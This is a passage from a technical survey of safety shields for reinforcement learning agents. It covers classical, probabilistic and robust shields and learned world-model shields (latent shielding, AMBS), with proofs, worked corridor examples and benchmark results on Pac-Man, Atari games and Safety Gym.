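where $\delta_G$ gives the next game state. The tank's shield refuses to open the valve above 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres can flow in and possibly none out, so opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank to its limit.

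The shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions before the agent chooses, or replace a forbidden action afterward. If the shield replaces actions, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe ones, so the shield has to stay on after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never violates the specification as long as the environment conforms to the abstraction. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that conforms to the abstraction, the action creates a risk of violation that no later choice can remove.

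The guarantee no longer holds once the environment behaves in a way the abstraction does not allow. The game counts any such behavior as a win for the system, because the shield only has to work in environments that match its model. For example, if the tank leaks, the water level may fall faster than the abstraction permits. Once the labels show this, the abstraction automaton enters its error state, every later state counts as won, and the shield allows every action. A designer could treat the mismatch as an alarm and hand control to a backup policy, but the construction does not include this.

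### Shields that allow a small risk

This kind of shield, called a classical shield, enforces absolute safety, which in many environments leaves the agent few or no actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) instead compute how likely a violation is after each action.

One of their test cases is the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze and has to avoid ghosts. They first learn how the ghosts move by watching them in small mazes and counting how often a ghost takes each turning when the player is, for example, nearby and to the north. They then build a safety-relevant quotient MDP, in which a state records only the positions of the player and the ghosts and who moves next. It leaves out the dots, which affect the score but not the danger. Each dot is either present or eaten, so every dot doubles the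 number of states in the full model. For the classic maze, the quotient has about $10^{12}$ states and the full model about $10^{50}$.

For each action $a$ in state $s$, the method computes $\text{val}_s(a)$, the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking that action. The smallest of these values is $\text{optval}_s$. A $\delta$-shield allows an action if

$$\delta \cdot \text{val}_s(a) \le \text{optval}_s,$$

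where $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 1$, it allows only the safest actions, and with $\delta = 0$ it blocks nothing. With $\delta = 0.5$, it allows any action whose risk is at most twice the lowest achievable.

Jansen and colleagues look only ten steps ahead, partly because errors in the learned ghost behaviour accumulate over longer horizons. Even so, $10^{12}$ states are too many to analyse at once, so they compute the shield separately for each state and ignore ghosts too far away to reach the player within ten steps, which doesn't affect the computed risk. They also analyse each ghost separately and combine the risks, which can underestimate the danger. Suppose the player is about to enter a junction, cannot turn back, and will meet a ghost at either exit. When each ghost is analysed alone, the other ghost's exit appears safe, so the combined risk is zero even though the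 ghosts will certainly catch the player.

With one ghost in a small maze, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts in a larger maze, the share rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four ghosts in the largest maze it stayed at zero, although the average score improved. Jansen and colleagues explain that a ten-step horizon is too short to prevent several ghosts from encircling the player. Treating the ghosts separately may also have contributed to the weaker results.

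### Why the small model gives the same risks

Leaving out the dots does not change the risk of any action. To see why, let $g$ be an abstraction that maps each full state $s$ to an abstract state $\bar{s} = g(s)$. The argument needs two premises:

1. The abstract state determines whether the full state is unsafe.
2. The probability of each next abstract state depends only on the current abstract state and the action. In symbols, the small model has a transition function $\bar{P}$ such that, for every full state $s$,

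$$\sum_{s' : g(s') = \bar{s}'} P(s'|s,a) = \bar{P}(\bar{s}'|g(s),a).$$

The same actions must also be available in all the states that the abstraction merges. Neither premise involves the reward.

Let $\rho_n(s)$ be the lowest probability of a violation within $n$ steps that any policy can achieve from state $s$. If $s$ is unsafe, this is 1 for every $n$. If $s$ is safe, then $\rho_0(s) = 0$ and

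$$\rho_{n+1}(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, \rho_n(s').$$

Define $\bar{\rho}_n$ in the same way for the small model. The claim is that $\rho_n(s) = \bar{\rho}_n(g(s))$ for every state and every $n$.

The proof is by induction. For $n = 0$, both sides are 1 in unsafe states and 0 in safe ones, and premise 1 ensures that the two models agree on which states are unsafe. Now suppose the claim holds for $n$ steps, and take any safe state $s$ and action $a$. The risk of the action in the full model is

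$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, \rho_n(s')
&= \sum_{\bar{s}'} \Big( \sum_{s' : g(s') = \bar{s}'} P(s'|s,a) \Big)\, \bar{\rho}_n(\bar{s}') \\
&= \sum_{\bar{s}'} \bar{P}(\bar{s}'|g(s),a)\, \bar{\rho}_n(\bar{s}').
\end{aligned}$$

The first line uses the induction hypothesis to replace $\rho_n$ with $\bar{\rho}_n$ and groups the full states that share an abstract state. The second line applies premise 2, which gives the risk of the same action in the small model. Since every action has the same risk in both models, the minimum risk is also the same, and the claim holds for $n + 1$ steps.

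A $\delta$-shield depends only on the risks of the actions, so it blocks the same actions in both models. The proof also shows that a policy that observes the full state cannot achieve a lower risk than one that observes only the abstract state.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues build both premises into their definition of an abstraction. They prove a more general result that allows uncertain transition probabilities and specifications that refer to history. A rule such as "keep the valve open for three seconds" satisfies premise 1 only if the model also stores how long the valve has been open, which the specification automaton records.

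### A corridor with a drop

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor with cells numbered 1 to 5. Cell 0 is a drop, and a wall closes the corridor after cell 5. At each step the robot chooses "left" or "right". Choosing "left" always moves it one cell left, while choosing "right" moves it one cell right with probability 0.9 and one cell left with probability 0.1.

The robot's risk of falling within two steps from cell 2 depends on its first move. If it chooses "right", it reaches cell 3 with probability 0.9 and can't fall on the next step. With probability 0.1 it slips to cell 1, where its best move is "right", with a 0.1 chance of falling. The two-step risk is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If it chooses "left", it always reaches cell 1, and the risk is 0.1. The table gives the risks for every cell, assuming the best second move.

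| Cell | Two-step risk after "right" | Two-step risk after "left" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 |

In cell 2, the lowest achievable risk is 0.01. A shield with $\delta = 0.5$ blocks "left" there, because 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which is more than 0.01. It would allow "left" only if $\delta$ were 0.1 or less. In cells 3 to 5, the $\delta = 0.5$ shield allows both moves.

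Now suppose the corridor's walls can have any of 1,000 patterns, and the robot can carry between 0 and 9 parcels. The full model has 5 × 1,000 × 10 = 50,000 states, not counting the drop. If the patterns and parcels don't affect where the drop is or how the robot moves, both premises hold for an abstraction that keeps only the cell number. This five-state model then gives exactly the same risks as the full model, so the shield blocks the same moves.

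The smaller model is also easier to learn. With two actions per state, it has 10 transition distributions to estimate instead of 100,000, and the robot can use every slip in cell 2 as evidence about cell 2, whatever is on the walls. An RSSM trained to reconstruct camera images would instead devote much of its latent state to the wall patterns.

The corridor also shows a weakness of the $\delta$-shield, which compares risks only with each other. With a horizon of five steps, the risk from cell 5 is 1 in 100,000 after "right" and 1 in 10,000 after "left". A shield with $\delta = 0.5$ now blocks "left", although the robot is as far from the drop as possible and the risk is tiny. If the robot could stand still without any risk, $\text{optval}_s$ would be zero, and for any $\delta$ above zero the shield would block every action with any risk at all. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in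 MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) found this in all its benchmarks, where the $\delta$-shield behaved just like a classical shield.

### What a probabilistic shield can guarantee

A shield's guarantee carries over from the small model to the full one, but a $\delta$-shield guarantees little even in the full model. It computes each action's risk assuming that every later choice will be the safest one, but it also allows riskier choices later. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can lead to a violation with high probability.

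In an example from Heck and colleagues, an agent makes two decisions and then faces an unavoidable 10% risk of disaster. At each decision, it can choose a harmless action or one with a further 10% risk. Taking a risky action raises the lowest achievable risk from 10% to 19%, which is less than double, so a shield with $\delta = 0.5$ allows it both times. Taking both brings the total risk to 27.1%, almost three times the minimum.

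To keep the total risk below a limit, a shield has to track the risks the agent has already taken. Even then, Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both enforce a limit strictly between 0 and 1 and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into room A or room B, and in each room it can either stop or drive into a wall. If the specification allows a 50% chance of a crash, a policy that crashes in only one of the rooms is acceptable, but a policy that crashes in both is not. In room A, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in room B. Preventing the crash may interfere with an acceptable policy, but allowing crashes in both rooms lets the unacceptable policy exceed the limit.

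Heck and colleagues enforce the limit and accept that the shield will block some safe policies. Their online shield at first allows only the safest actions. After each episode, it starts to allow those of the agent's proposed choices that it can add without letting any policy exceed the limit. The table shows their results for an agent trained only for reward, with a limit of 5% on the probability of a violation. Each cell gives the violation probability, then the share of the agent's proposed actions that the shield allowed. The additive $\delta$-shield is a variant that limits the difference from the lowest risk rather than the ratio to it.

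| Task | No shield | Classical shield | Additive $\delta$-shield | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a pit | 12.5% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 2% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0% / 77% | 47.9% / 100% | 4.7% / 84% |
| Drone delivery, small | 24.0% | 0% / 21% | 0.1% / 21% | 4.9% / 25% |
| Drone delivery, large | 91.2% | 0% / 16% | 0% / 16% | 5.0% / 25% |

In power management, the additive $\delta$-shield blocked nothing and exceeded the limit almost tenfold. On the other tasks, it blocked nearly as much as the classical shield. The online shield stayed within the limit on every task but allowed only slightly more actions than the classical shield. These results assume a fully known MDP, and Heck and colleagues leave the extension to safety-relevant quotients for future work.

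### What the small model leaves undecided

An agent that knows the risk of every action can avoid danger. A backup policy needs nothing more, because it can pick the action with the lowest risk. A planner can also use a model of only the safety-relevant variables to restrict its search to allowed actions.

But the small model cannot rank those actions by reward. In cell 4 of the corridor, the two-step shield allows both moves, and the better one depends on where the parcels have to go, which the five-state model does not include. The agent needs to get this information elsewhere, such as from a larger world model or a policy trained without a model. If the larger model is wrong about the parcels, the robot may deliver them late, but it will not fall more often than the shield permits.

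The small model can also make the agent give up reward that it could have earned safely. Suppose a shortcut carries a 10% risk of a fall, the specification allows 1%, and the robot has nine parcels in one episode out of ten. A policy that takes the shortcut only when the robot has nine parcels, and takes no other risks, has an overall risk of 1%, which meets the specification. But a shield whose model leaves out the parcels cannot account for how rarely the robot would take the shortcut, so it has to block the shortcut. To prove that their shield preserves the best achievable reward, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore need a further condition, that each sequence of abstract states and actions corresponds to a single sequence of full states. Randomly varying parcel counts would violate this condition. Meeting the safety limit requires only the first two premises.

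### When a missing variable matters

Premise 1 fails if the abstraction merges a safe state with an unsafe one. Suppose a worker sometimes stands in cell 4, where the robot could hit them, and the model stores only the robot's position. Then no single label for cell 4 is always right. A cautious designer can always label it unsafe, which protects the worker but prevents the robot from ever passing through it to reach cell 5.

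A failure of premise 2 is harder to notice, because every state still has the right label. Suppose the robot slips 10% of the time with a full battery and 40% with a low one. The cell number alone then no longer determines where the robot is likely to go next. From cell 2, the two-step risk of moving right is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 with a full battery and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 with a low one.

Averaging over battery levels doesn't solve the problem. If the battery is low a tenth of the time, the robot slips in 13% of all moves. A model that leaves out the battery can learn this average exactly, but it then gives a two-step risk of 0.13 × 0.13, or about 0.017. The true average risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.025, because a battery that is low on the first move is still low on the second. The model therefore understates the two-step risk by about a third.

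The simplest fix is to add the battery's charge to the model. With two battery levels, the model has 10 states instead of 5, still far fewer than 50,000. Premise 2 holds again, provided the charge and the action determine how quickly the battery drains.

If the robot can't measure its charge, the designer can allow for every slip probability that the battery might cause. A robust MDP does this by giving each state and action a set $\mathcal{P}(\bar{s},a)$ of possible transition distributions instead of a single one. For safe states, the shield computes the risk under the worst distribution in the set:

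$$\bar{\rho}_{n+1}(\bar{s}) = \min_a \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(\bar{s},a)} \sum_{\bar{s}'} \mu(\bar{s}')\, \bar{\rho}_n(\bar{s}').$$

The earlier induction still works, with an inequality in place of the equality. If the set contains the true distribution for every battery level, its worst case is at least as bad as the true distribution at each step, so the computed risk is never below the true risk. Such a model is called an over-approximation because it includes some impossible outcomes along with all the possible ones.

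However, a shield that does not use the battery level is more conservative. With slip probabilities between 0.1 and 0.4, the worst-case risk from cell 2 is 0.16 after "right" and 0.4 after "left". Under a limit of 0.2, the shield always blocks "left", even when the battery is full and the risk is only 0.1.

A classical shield ignores probabilities. Every move in the corridor can slip, so the environment player can push the robot from cell 5 to the drop whatever the robot does. The winning region is empty, so no classical shield exists.

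Over-approximation can also make the $\delta$-shield more permissive. With a full battery, the exact risks in cell 2 are 0.01 for the safer action and 0.1 for "left". A shield with $\delta = 0.3$ blocks "left" because 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 is more than 0.01. With the worst-case risks of 0.16 and 0.4, the same shield allows "left" because 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 is less than 0.16. The $\delta$-rule depends on the ratio between the two risks, so overestimating both can lead the shield to allow a dangerous action.

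Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this by giving the shield a budget for the total probability of a violation. The shield allows a choice only if it can assign a new budget to each possible next state while keeping the worst-case average within the current budget. Each new budget must also be at least the lowest risk achievable from its state.

Suppose the robot starts in cell 2 with two steps to go and a budget of 0.2. If it moves right and slips to cell 1, it needs a budget of 0.4 there, because even its best move may slip with probability 0.4. In the worst case this uses up 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of the original 0.2. The remaining 0.04 goes to cell 3, which the robot reaches with probability 0.6, so its budget there is 0.04/0.6, or about 0.067. If the robot moves left, it is certain to reach cell 1, where it would need a budget of 0.4, so the shield blocks that move. Because the budget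 changes with every choice, the agent cannot exceed the limit by taking many small risks one after another.

The same method can handle transition probabilities learned from data. If the robot slips in 10 of 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the slip probability is about 5% to 18%. With 100 slips in 1,000 trials, it narrows to about 8% to 12%. The shield uses the worst value in the interval. A smaller model also needs less data, because it has fewer intervals that must all be right at once. With more transitions, each interval needs a higher confidence level to keep the overall confidence at 95%, and it then takes more data to keep the interval equally narrow.

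Transitions that never appear in the data are harder to handle. If none of 100 trials leads to a particular cell, the upper end of the interval for the probability of reaching it is still almost 4%. A worst-case model must therefore allow for unlikely jumps from any cell to any other, unless the designer knows which transitions are possible or assumes a minimum probability for those that are.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shields on three tasks, including Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. Their robust shields met the required safety probability throughout. Shields that used the most likely transition probabilities instead of intervals often missed it with small or moderate numbers of samples. With very few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no robust shield existed. With somewhat more data, the agents were safe but earned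 less reward. Each safety estimate rests on only 15 test episodes in each of three runs, so the proof is stronger evidence for the robust shields than the measurements are. The method also needs a simulator, because it samples every action in every state.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) warn in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* that over-approximations and abstractions can cause too much caution, which stops an agent from exploring properly and finding its best policy. They instead reduce the computation by analysing only the states that the agent could reach in the near future. For example, while a robot travels down a corridor, their shield computes the risk of each turning the robot could take at the end.

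Confidence intervals account for having too few samples, but not for a missing variable. If the battery was almost always full during data collection, more data narrows the interval around a slip rate of 10%, and the 40% rate with a low battery falls outside it. The proof for learned models assumes that the abstraction satisfies both premises. A designer has to realise that the battery matters before adding it to the model or widening the intervals. If the model uses a short list of named variables, an engineer can at least ask whether each variable left out affects the danger or the robot's movements, but a learned latent state doesn't come with such a list.

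## Shields that look ahead in a learned latent space

The shields in the previous section need an explicit list of states and transitions, which nobody can write for camera images or the screen of a video game. A shield can instead simulate the next few steps each time the agent proposes an action, and intervene if the simulation leads to an unsafe state. It can run the simulation with the environment's own program or with a learned world model.

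### Looking ahead with the simulator itself

Bounded prescience shielding (BPS), which Giacobbe and colleagues proposed for Atari games in 2021, looks ahead by running the game program itself. It allows an action if at least one sequence of $H$ steps starting with that action contains no violation, and otherwise substitutes an action that meets this condition. If every sequence of $H$ steps contains a violation, the shield cannot prevent one.

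In the worst case, BPS has to try every sequence of actions. With six actions, there are 7,776 sequences of 5 steps and 470 billion of 15 steps. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, report that Giacobbe and colleagues looked 5 steps ahead. This was enough to reduce violations of several "shallow" safety rules, which leading Atari agents had regularly broken.

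A short look-ahead horizon misses dangers that build up slowly. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a robot that looks two squares ahead on a grid. It steps onto a conveyor belt that leads to a vat of acid, and by the time the acid is within range, no action can save it. A classical shield avoids this because it works backwards from the unsafe states with no limit on the number of steps. BPS also needs the simulator whenever the agent acts, so it can't protect a robot that moves among people.

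### Replacing the simulator with a world model

In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, He, León and Belardinelli (2021) replaced the simulator with an RSSM and called the approach latent shielding. They extended Dreamer with a violation head, a small network that labels each latent state as safe or unsafe. They trained it on recorded steps, weighting unsafe steps three times as heavily as safe ones. A person still has to define which states are unsafe, but doesn't have to describe how the environment changes.

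Before each action, the shield does the following:

1. It rolls the model forward several times from the current latent state, starting with the proposed action and continuing with the task policy's own actions plus a little noise.
2. It counts a rollout as unsafe if the violation head labels any state in it as unsafe.
3. If the share of unsafe rollouts exceeds a threshold, it tries the other actions until it finds a safe one. If it finds none, it acts at random.

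Sampling what the policy is likely to do takes much less computation than trying every sequence, but it makes the estimate noisy. In one task, He and colleagues used 10 rollouts and a threshold of 0.15, so the shield intervened when at least two rollouts were unsafe. An action with a 30% risk in the model would still pass about 15% of the time.

The shield also affects training. Whenever it intervenes or a violation occurs, the agent receives a negative reward in place of the usual one, which teaches the task policy to stop proposing such actions. The shield stays off at first because an untrained violation head might label every state as unsafe, and the shield would then block the exploration that could correct the mistake. In a grid world, He and colleagues left the shield off for 10 episodes, phased it in over the next 20, and then kept it on. Agents trained on this schedule earned more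 reward in their first 100 episodes than agents shielded from the start. He and colleagues don't report how many extra violations the delay caused.

In the grid world, the agent sees an image and has to reach targets without entering red squares. A second task, Cliff Driver, requires a car to get close to a cliff edge as fast as possible without going over. The car's controls sometimes stick and repeat the previous action. Each table cell gives the violations per test episode, then the total violations during training, averaged over five runs.

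| Task | Latent shield | No shield | BPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, fixed layout | 0.30 / 1,262 | 2.25 / 2,306 | 0 / 0 |
| Grid world, varying layouts | 4.50 / 14,018 | 33.7 / 15,309 | 0 / 0 |
| Cliff Driver, controls stick 10% of the time | 0 / 58 | 0 / 90 | 0 / 24 |
| Cliff Driver, controls stick 50% of the time | 0.18 / 92 | 0.54 / 158 | 0.22 / 80 |

The latent shield cut test violations in the grid world by a factor of more than seven, and its agents also earned more reward than the others. It reduced violations much less during training. With varying layouts, the reduction in training violations was only 8%, less than the variation between runs. This is a basic limit of the method, because the violation head can't be trained to detect violations until the agent has committed some. In the most random version of Cliff Driver, the latent shield used at most 20 rollouts per step and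 did about as well as BPS, which used 1,024.

He and colleagues also decoded imagined rollouts into images to compare the agents' world models. The latent-shielded agent's model predicted ten steps accurately, while the BPS agent's model did worse. They suggest that the BPS agent never entered an unsafe state, so its model had no examples of one to learn from. A shield that worked perfectly from the first step would therefore leave a learned model without data it needs. After training, an engineer can also use decoded rollouts to see the predicted accident that made the shield intervene.

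### Approximate model-based shielding

Latent shielding looked only 2 steps ahead in the grid world and 6 in Cliff Driver. In *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) extended the horizon to 30 steps with AMBS. The method builds on DreamerV3 and adds three parts to the agent.

The first replaces the violation head with a cost head. The cost is 10 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the head can predict any value in between. This helps when the timing of an accident is uncertain. Suppose the model predicts a collision at step 8, 9 or 10, each with probability one third. A classifier that needs more than 50% confidence would label all three states as safe. The cost head predicts about 3.3 for each, and the sum is about 10, the cost of one violation, which shows that a collision is almost certain.

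The second is a backup policy, which AMBS trains on imagined rollouts to minimise cost without regard to reward. The third is a pair of safety critics for the task policy. They let the shield account for violations beyond the end of its 15-step rollouts without using longer ones, in which the model's errors would accumulate. A further head predicts violations, and AMBS treats each one as the end of an episode, so the critics count only the first and their estimates should not exceed 10.

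The cost of a rollout $\tau$ with $H = 15$ steps is

$$\text{cost}(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{H-1} \gamma^{t-1}\hat{c}_t + \gamma^{H-1}\min(v_1, v_2),$$

where $\hat{c}_t$ is the predicted cost at step $t$ and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the critics' estimates for the last state. (Goodall and Belardinelli leave out the factor $\gamma^{H-1}$. Without it, the check would reach to step 44 instead of step 30.) With $C = 10$ for the cost of a violation and $T = 30$ for the look-ahead horizon, the rollout counts as safe if

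$$\text{cost}(\tau) < \gamma^{T-1} C.$$

With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, this limit is 9.17. A violation that is certain to occur at step 30 has a discounted cost equal to the limit, so the rollout fails. If the violation comes one step later, its discounted cost is 9.14 and the rollout passes.

The critics extend the horizon less than this suggests, because they estimate the average cost over possible futures. Suppose every rollout ends in a state from which the task policy has a 50% chance of a violation in the next few steps and is otherwise safe. Accurate critics would estimate a cost of about 5 for each of these states, well below the limit, so the shield would count every rollout as safe. The shield therefore detects a violation between steps 15 and 30 only if it is already almost certain at step 15.

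Taking the lower of the two estimates makes the check even more lenient. Goodall and Belardinelli do this to reduce conservatism, since learned critics tend to overestimate cost, but the same choice made SPOWL unsafe.

### The acceptance rule

The shield samples $m$ rollouts and calculates the share $\tilde{\mu}$ that are safe. The aim is to let an action through only if the probability of staying safe is at least $1 - \Delta$. Because $\tilde{\mu}$ may be wrong by up to $\epsilon$, the rule adds a margin:

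$$\tilde{\mu} \ge 1 - \Delta + \epsilon.$$

If the rule fails, the backup policy chooses the action instead. Goodall and Belardinelli used $\Delta = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 0.09$ and $m = 512$, so at least 99% of the rollouts, or 507 of the 512, have to be safe.

This makes the shield much stricter than its nominal limit of 10%. It allows an action only if at most five rollouts are unsafe, so it blocks an action with a 2% risk in the model about 94% of the time, and one with a 1% risk about 40% of the time. In their earlier paper, Goodall and Belardinelli mention subtracting the margin instead, which would allow an action with only 415 safe rollouts. They chose the strict version because it rarely accepts an action whose risk exceeds the limit.

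The limit applies only to the next 30 steps, not the whole episode. An agent with a 10% risk of a violation in every 30-step window would have a 96% chance of at least one in 900 steps.

### How many rollouts and how good a model

The estimate $\tilde{\mu}$ can be wrong because the shield samples too few rollouts or because the model is inaccurate. If the model were perfect, Hoeffding's inequality would bound the sampling error:

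$$\Pr(|\tilde{\mu} - \mu| \ge \epsilon) \le 2e^{-2m\epsilon^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the true probability of staying safe. The estimate is then within $\epsilon$ of the truth, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, if

$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

With 512 rollouts and $\epsilon = 0.09$, the failure probability $\delta$ is about 0.0005.

For a learned model, the theorem also needs a measure of model error. The total variation distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

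$$D_{\text{TV}}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|,$$

which equals the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to any event. If a robot slips in 10% of its moves and the model predicts 13%, the distance is 0.03. Goodall and Belardinelli require the distance between the true and predicted next-state distributions to be at most $\alpha \le \epsilon/n$ in every state, where $n$ is the number of steps. They then allow half of $\epsilon$ for model error and half for sampling error, which raises the number of rollouts to

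$$m \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

Goodall and Belardinelli's published settings do not give the confidence they state. They list a failure probability of 0.01, but this formula gives about 0.25 for their 512 rollouts. A similar one-sided bound they refer to, which counts only overestimates of safety, would give 0.13. Reaching 0.01 would take 1,309 rollouts, or 1,138 with the one-sided bound.

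This gap matters little in practice, because Hoeffding's inequality gives a very loose bound when risks are small. If an action had a 5.5% risk in the model, the chance of five or fewer unsafe rollouts would be less than one in ten million. The number of rollouts is adequate, and the guarantee depends mainly on the model.

With $\epsilon = 0.09$ and $n = 30$, the distance may be at most 0.003 in every state, which is a severe requirement. It is still not strict enough, because the proof contains an error. The proof bounds the model's effect on the probability of a safe rollout by $\alpha n/2$, or 0.045. This bound comes from averaging the distribution of states over the 30 steps, but whether a rollout is safe depends on all the steps together. Suppose the true environment has a 0.3% chance of a violation at each step and the model predicts none. The distance is 0.003 at every step, which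 the theorem allows, but the true chance of a violation within 30 steps is $1 - 0.997^{30}$, or 8.6%. The correct bound is $\alpha n$, so the model's error must be at most $\epsilon/(2n)$, or 0.0015 per step.

Goodall and Belardinelli also calculate how much data an agent needs for such accuracy when it can count transitions in a table. By their formula, an agent in a grid world with four actions and four possible next squares must try each action in a state about 14 million times to reach a distance of 0.003 with 99% confidence. Halving the permitted distance would quadruple the number of trials.

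A further theorem concerns agents that can't see the full state. Suppose the latent state $b$ holds everything that the agent's history reveals about the true state $s$. Then

$$D(\mathcal{T}(s'|b), \hat{\mathcal{T}}(s'|b)) \le D(\mathcal{T}(b'|b), \hat{\mathcal{T}}(b'|b)),$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the true transition distribution under the task policy, $\hat{\mathcal{T}}$ is the model's version, and $D$ may be the total variation distance or a similar measure. In words, a model that predicts the next latent state well also predicts the next true state well. Goodall and Belardinelli use this to justify the RSSM, whose KL term trains it to predict the next latent state. But the theorem assumes that the latent state has left out nothing that matters. If the RSSM never encoded a hazard, it could predict its own latent states perfectly and still miss every collision.

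### Where errors matter

Goodall and Belardinelli call their condition on the model "quite strong" and remark that accuracy may be necessary only in the safety-relevant part of the state space. They do not define this part, but an exact formula for the error shows what it has to contain. Let $\mu_n(s)$ be the true probability of staying safe for $n$ steps from state $s$, and $\hat{\mu}_n(s)$ the model's prediction. Replacing the model with the true environment one step at a time gives

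$$\mu_n(s) - \hat{\mu}_n(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s'} \big(\mathcal{T}(s'|s_t) - \hat{\mathcal{T}}(s'|s_t)\big)\, \hat{\mu}_{n-t-1}(s')\Big],$$

where the expectation runs over true paths from $s$ and counts only those still safe at step $t$.

An error therefore has no effect if it occurs in a state the agent cannot reach within the horizon, or if it only shifts probability between next states that are equally safe according to the model. A model might get the colour of every wall wrong, with a total variation distance of 1, and still predict the risk exactly. However, $\mathcal{T}$ includes the task policy's choice of action. If the policy turns left at red walls, the wall colour affects where the robot goes, so an error in the colour can cause an error in the predicted risk.

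### Results on five Atari games

Goodall and Belardinelli tested AMBS on five Atari games with the safety rules from BPS. In Kung Fu Master, for example, the player must not lose energy or a life, and in Enduro the car must not crash. They compared AMBS with plain DreamerV3, DreamerV3 with the Augmented Lagrangian, and two model-free agents that ignore safety, IQN and Rainbow. The table gives the total violations over 10 million training steps.

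| Game | AMBS | DreamerV3 | DreamerV3 with Lagrangian | IQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 12,638 | 18,745 | 16,802 | 24,462 | 24,019 |
| Double Dunk | 66,248 | 877,499 | 359,018 | 188,363 | did not converge |
| Enduro | 132,147 | 167,933 | 174,217 | 129,012 | 108,000 |
| Kung Fu Master | 10,936 | 427,476 | 567,559 | 284,909 | 612,762 |
| Seaquest | 40,147 | 73,641 | 64,679 | 53,516 | 67,101 |

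AMBS had fewer violations than DreamerV3 in every game. The reduction was 97% in Kung Fu Master and 92% in Double Dunk, but only 21% in Enduro, where both model-free agents had fewer violations than AMBS even though they had no shield. Goodall and Belardinelli have no firm explanation for this, but suggest that DreamerV3 may be less suited to Enduro.

Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The Lagrangian agent is also a weak comparison because it kept settings that As and colleagues chose for Safety Gym. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest it may need more careful tuning.

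The shield reduced the agents' best scores by at most a few points. In Seaquest, the best episode scored 145,550 with AMBS and 4,860 with plain DreamerV3. Avoiding violations usually helps the player score in these games, so the shield rarely conflicts with the task policy. Even with this advantage, agents using AMBS committed more than 10,000 violations in every game. AMBS has to learn the model, the critics and the backup policy from scratch, and until then it offers few guarantees.

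### When the policy and the shield compete

Reward and safety conflict in Safety Gym, unlike in these Atari games. In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) found that an unmodified AMBS agent's rewards varied widely there. They suspect that the task policy and the backup policy were competing for control. The task policy drives towards a goal behind a hazard, the shield detects the danger, and the backup policy brakes. The task policy then proposes the same route again, so the robot neither crosses the hazard nor goes round it.

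The task policy was trained only on reward, so nothing in its training encouraged it to find a detour. Latent shielding had addressed this by penalizing the agent whenever the shield intervened. Goodall and Belardinelli had described the lack of such a penalty as an advantage of their Atari method, but they added one for Safety Gym. The simplest version trains a critic to estimate future penalties and adds its estimate to the task policy's objective. Two other versions change the policy's training gradient directly, and they made the policy more stable late in training. Goodall and Belardinelli report far fewer total violations than with other safety-aware algorithms, while the agent still earned good rewards.

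They also extend the guarantee to continuous states and actions with Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation by the KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{TV}}(P, Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}[P \,\|\, Q]}.$$

The inequality guarantees a distance of at most 0.003 only if the divergence is at most 0.000018 nats. But DreamerV3 stops reducing its KL term once it falls below 1 nat, and at that level the inequality only guarantees a distance below 0.71. The model's predictions may be much better than this, because part of the KL term comes from new information in each image, not from forecast error. Still, a low training loss does not show that the model meets the theorem's condition.

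### Predicting the task policy takes more variables

The sufficiency result in the previous section concerned the lowest risk any policy can achieve after an action. Latent shielding and AMBS instead estimate the risk if the task policy stays in control. They therefore need a model that predicts the task policy's actions and every variable those actions depend on.

The corridor with the drop shows the difference if we add a lamp that is green in half of all episodes and red in the others. The lamp does not affect the drop or how each action moves the robot, so the five-state model still gives the exact lowest risk for every action. The task policy always goes left when the lamp is green and right when it is red, because the colour shows where the parcels have to go. When the robot is in cell 3 and the lamp is green, the policy therefore proposes "left". The table gives the risk of falling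 within three steps, including this one.

| Who chooses the next two moves | What the model keeps | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| The safest possible policy | Cell | 1% |
| The task policy | Cell and lamp | 100% |
| The task policy | Cell | 30% |

In the last row, the model can represent only that the policy goes left half the time. With slips included, each move takes the robot left with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so the model estimates the probability of two such moves in a row as 0.30. The true risk is 100%, and the estimate is wrong because the model leaves out a lamp that has nothing to do with danger.

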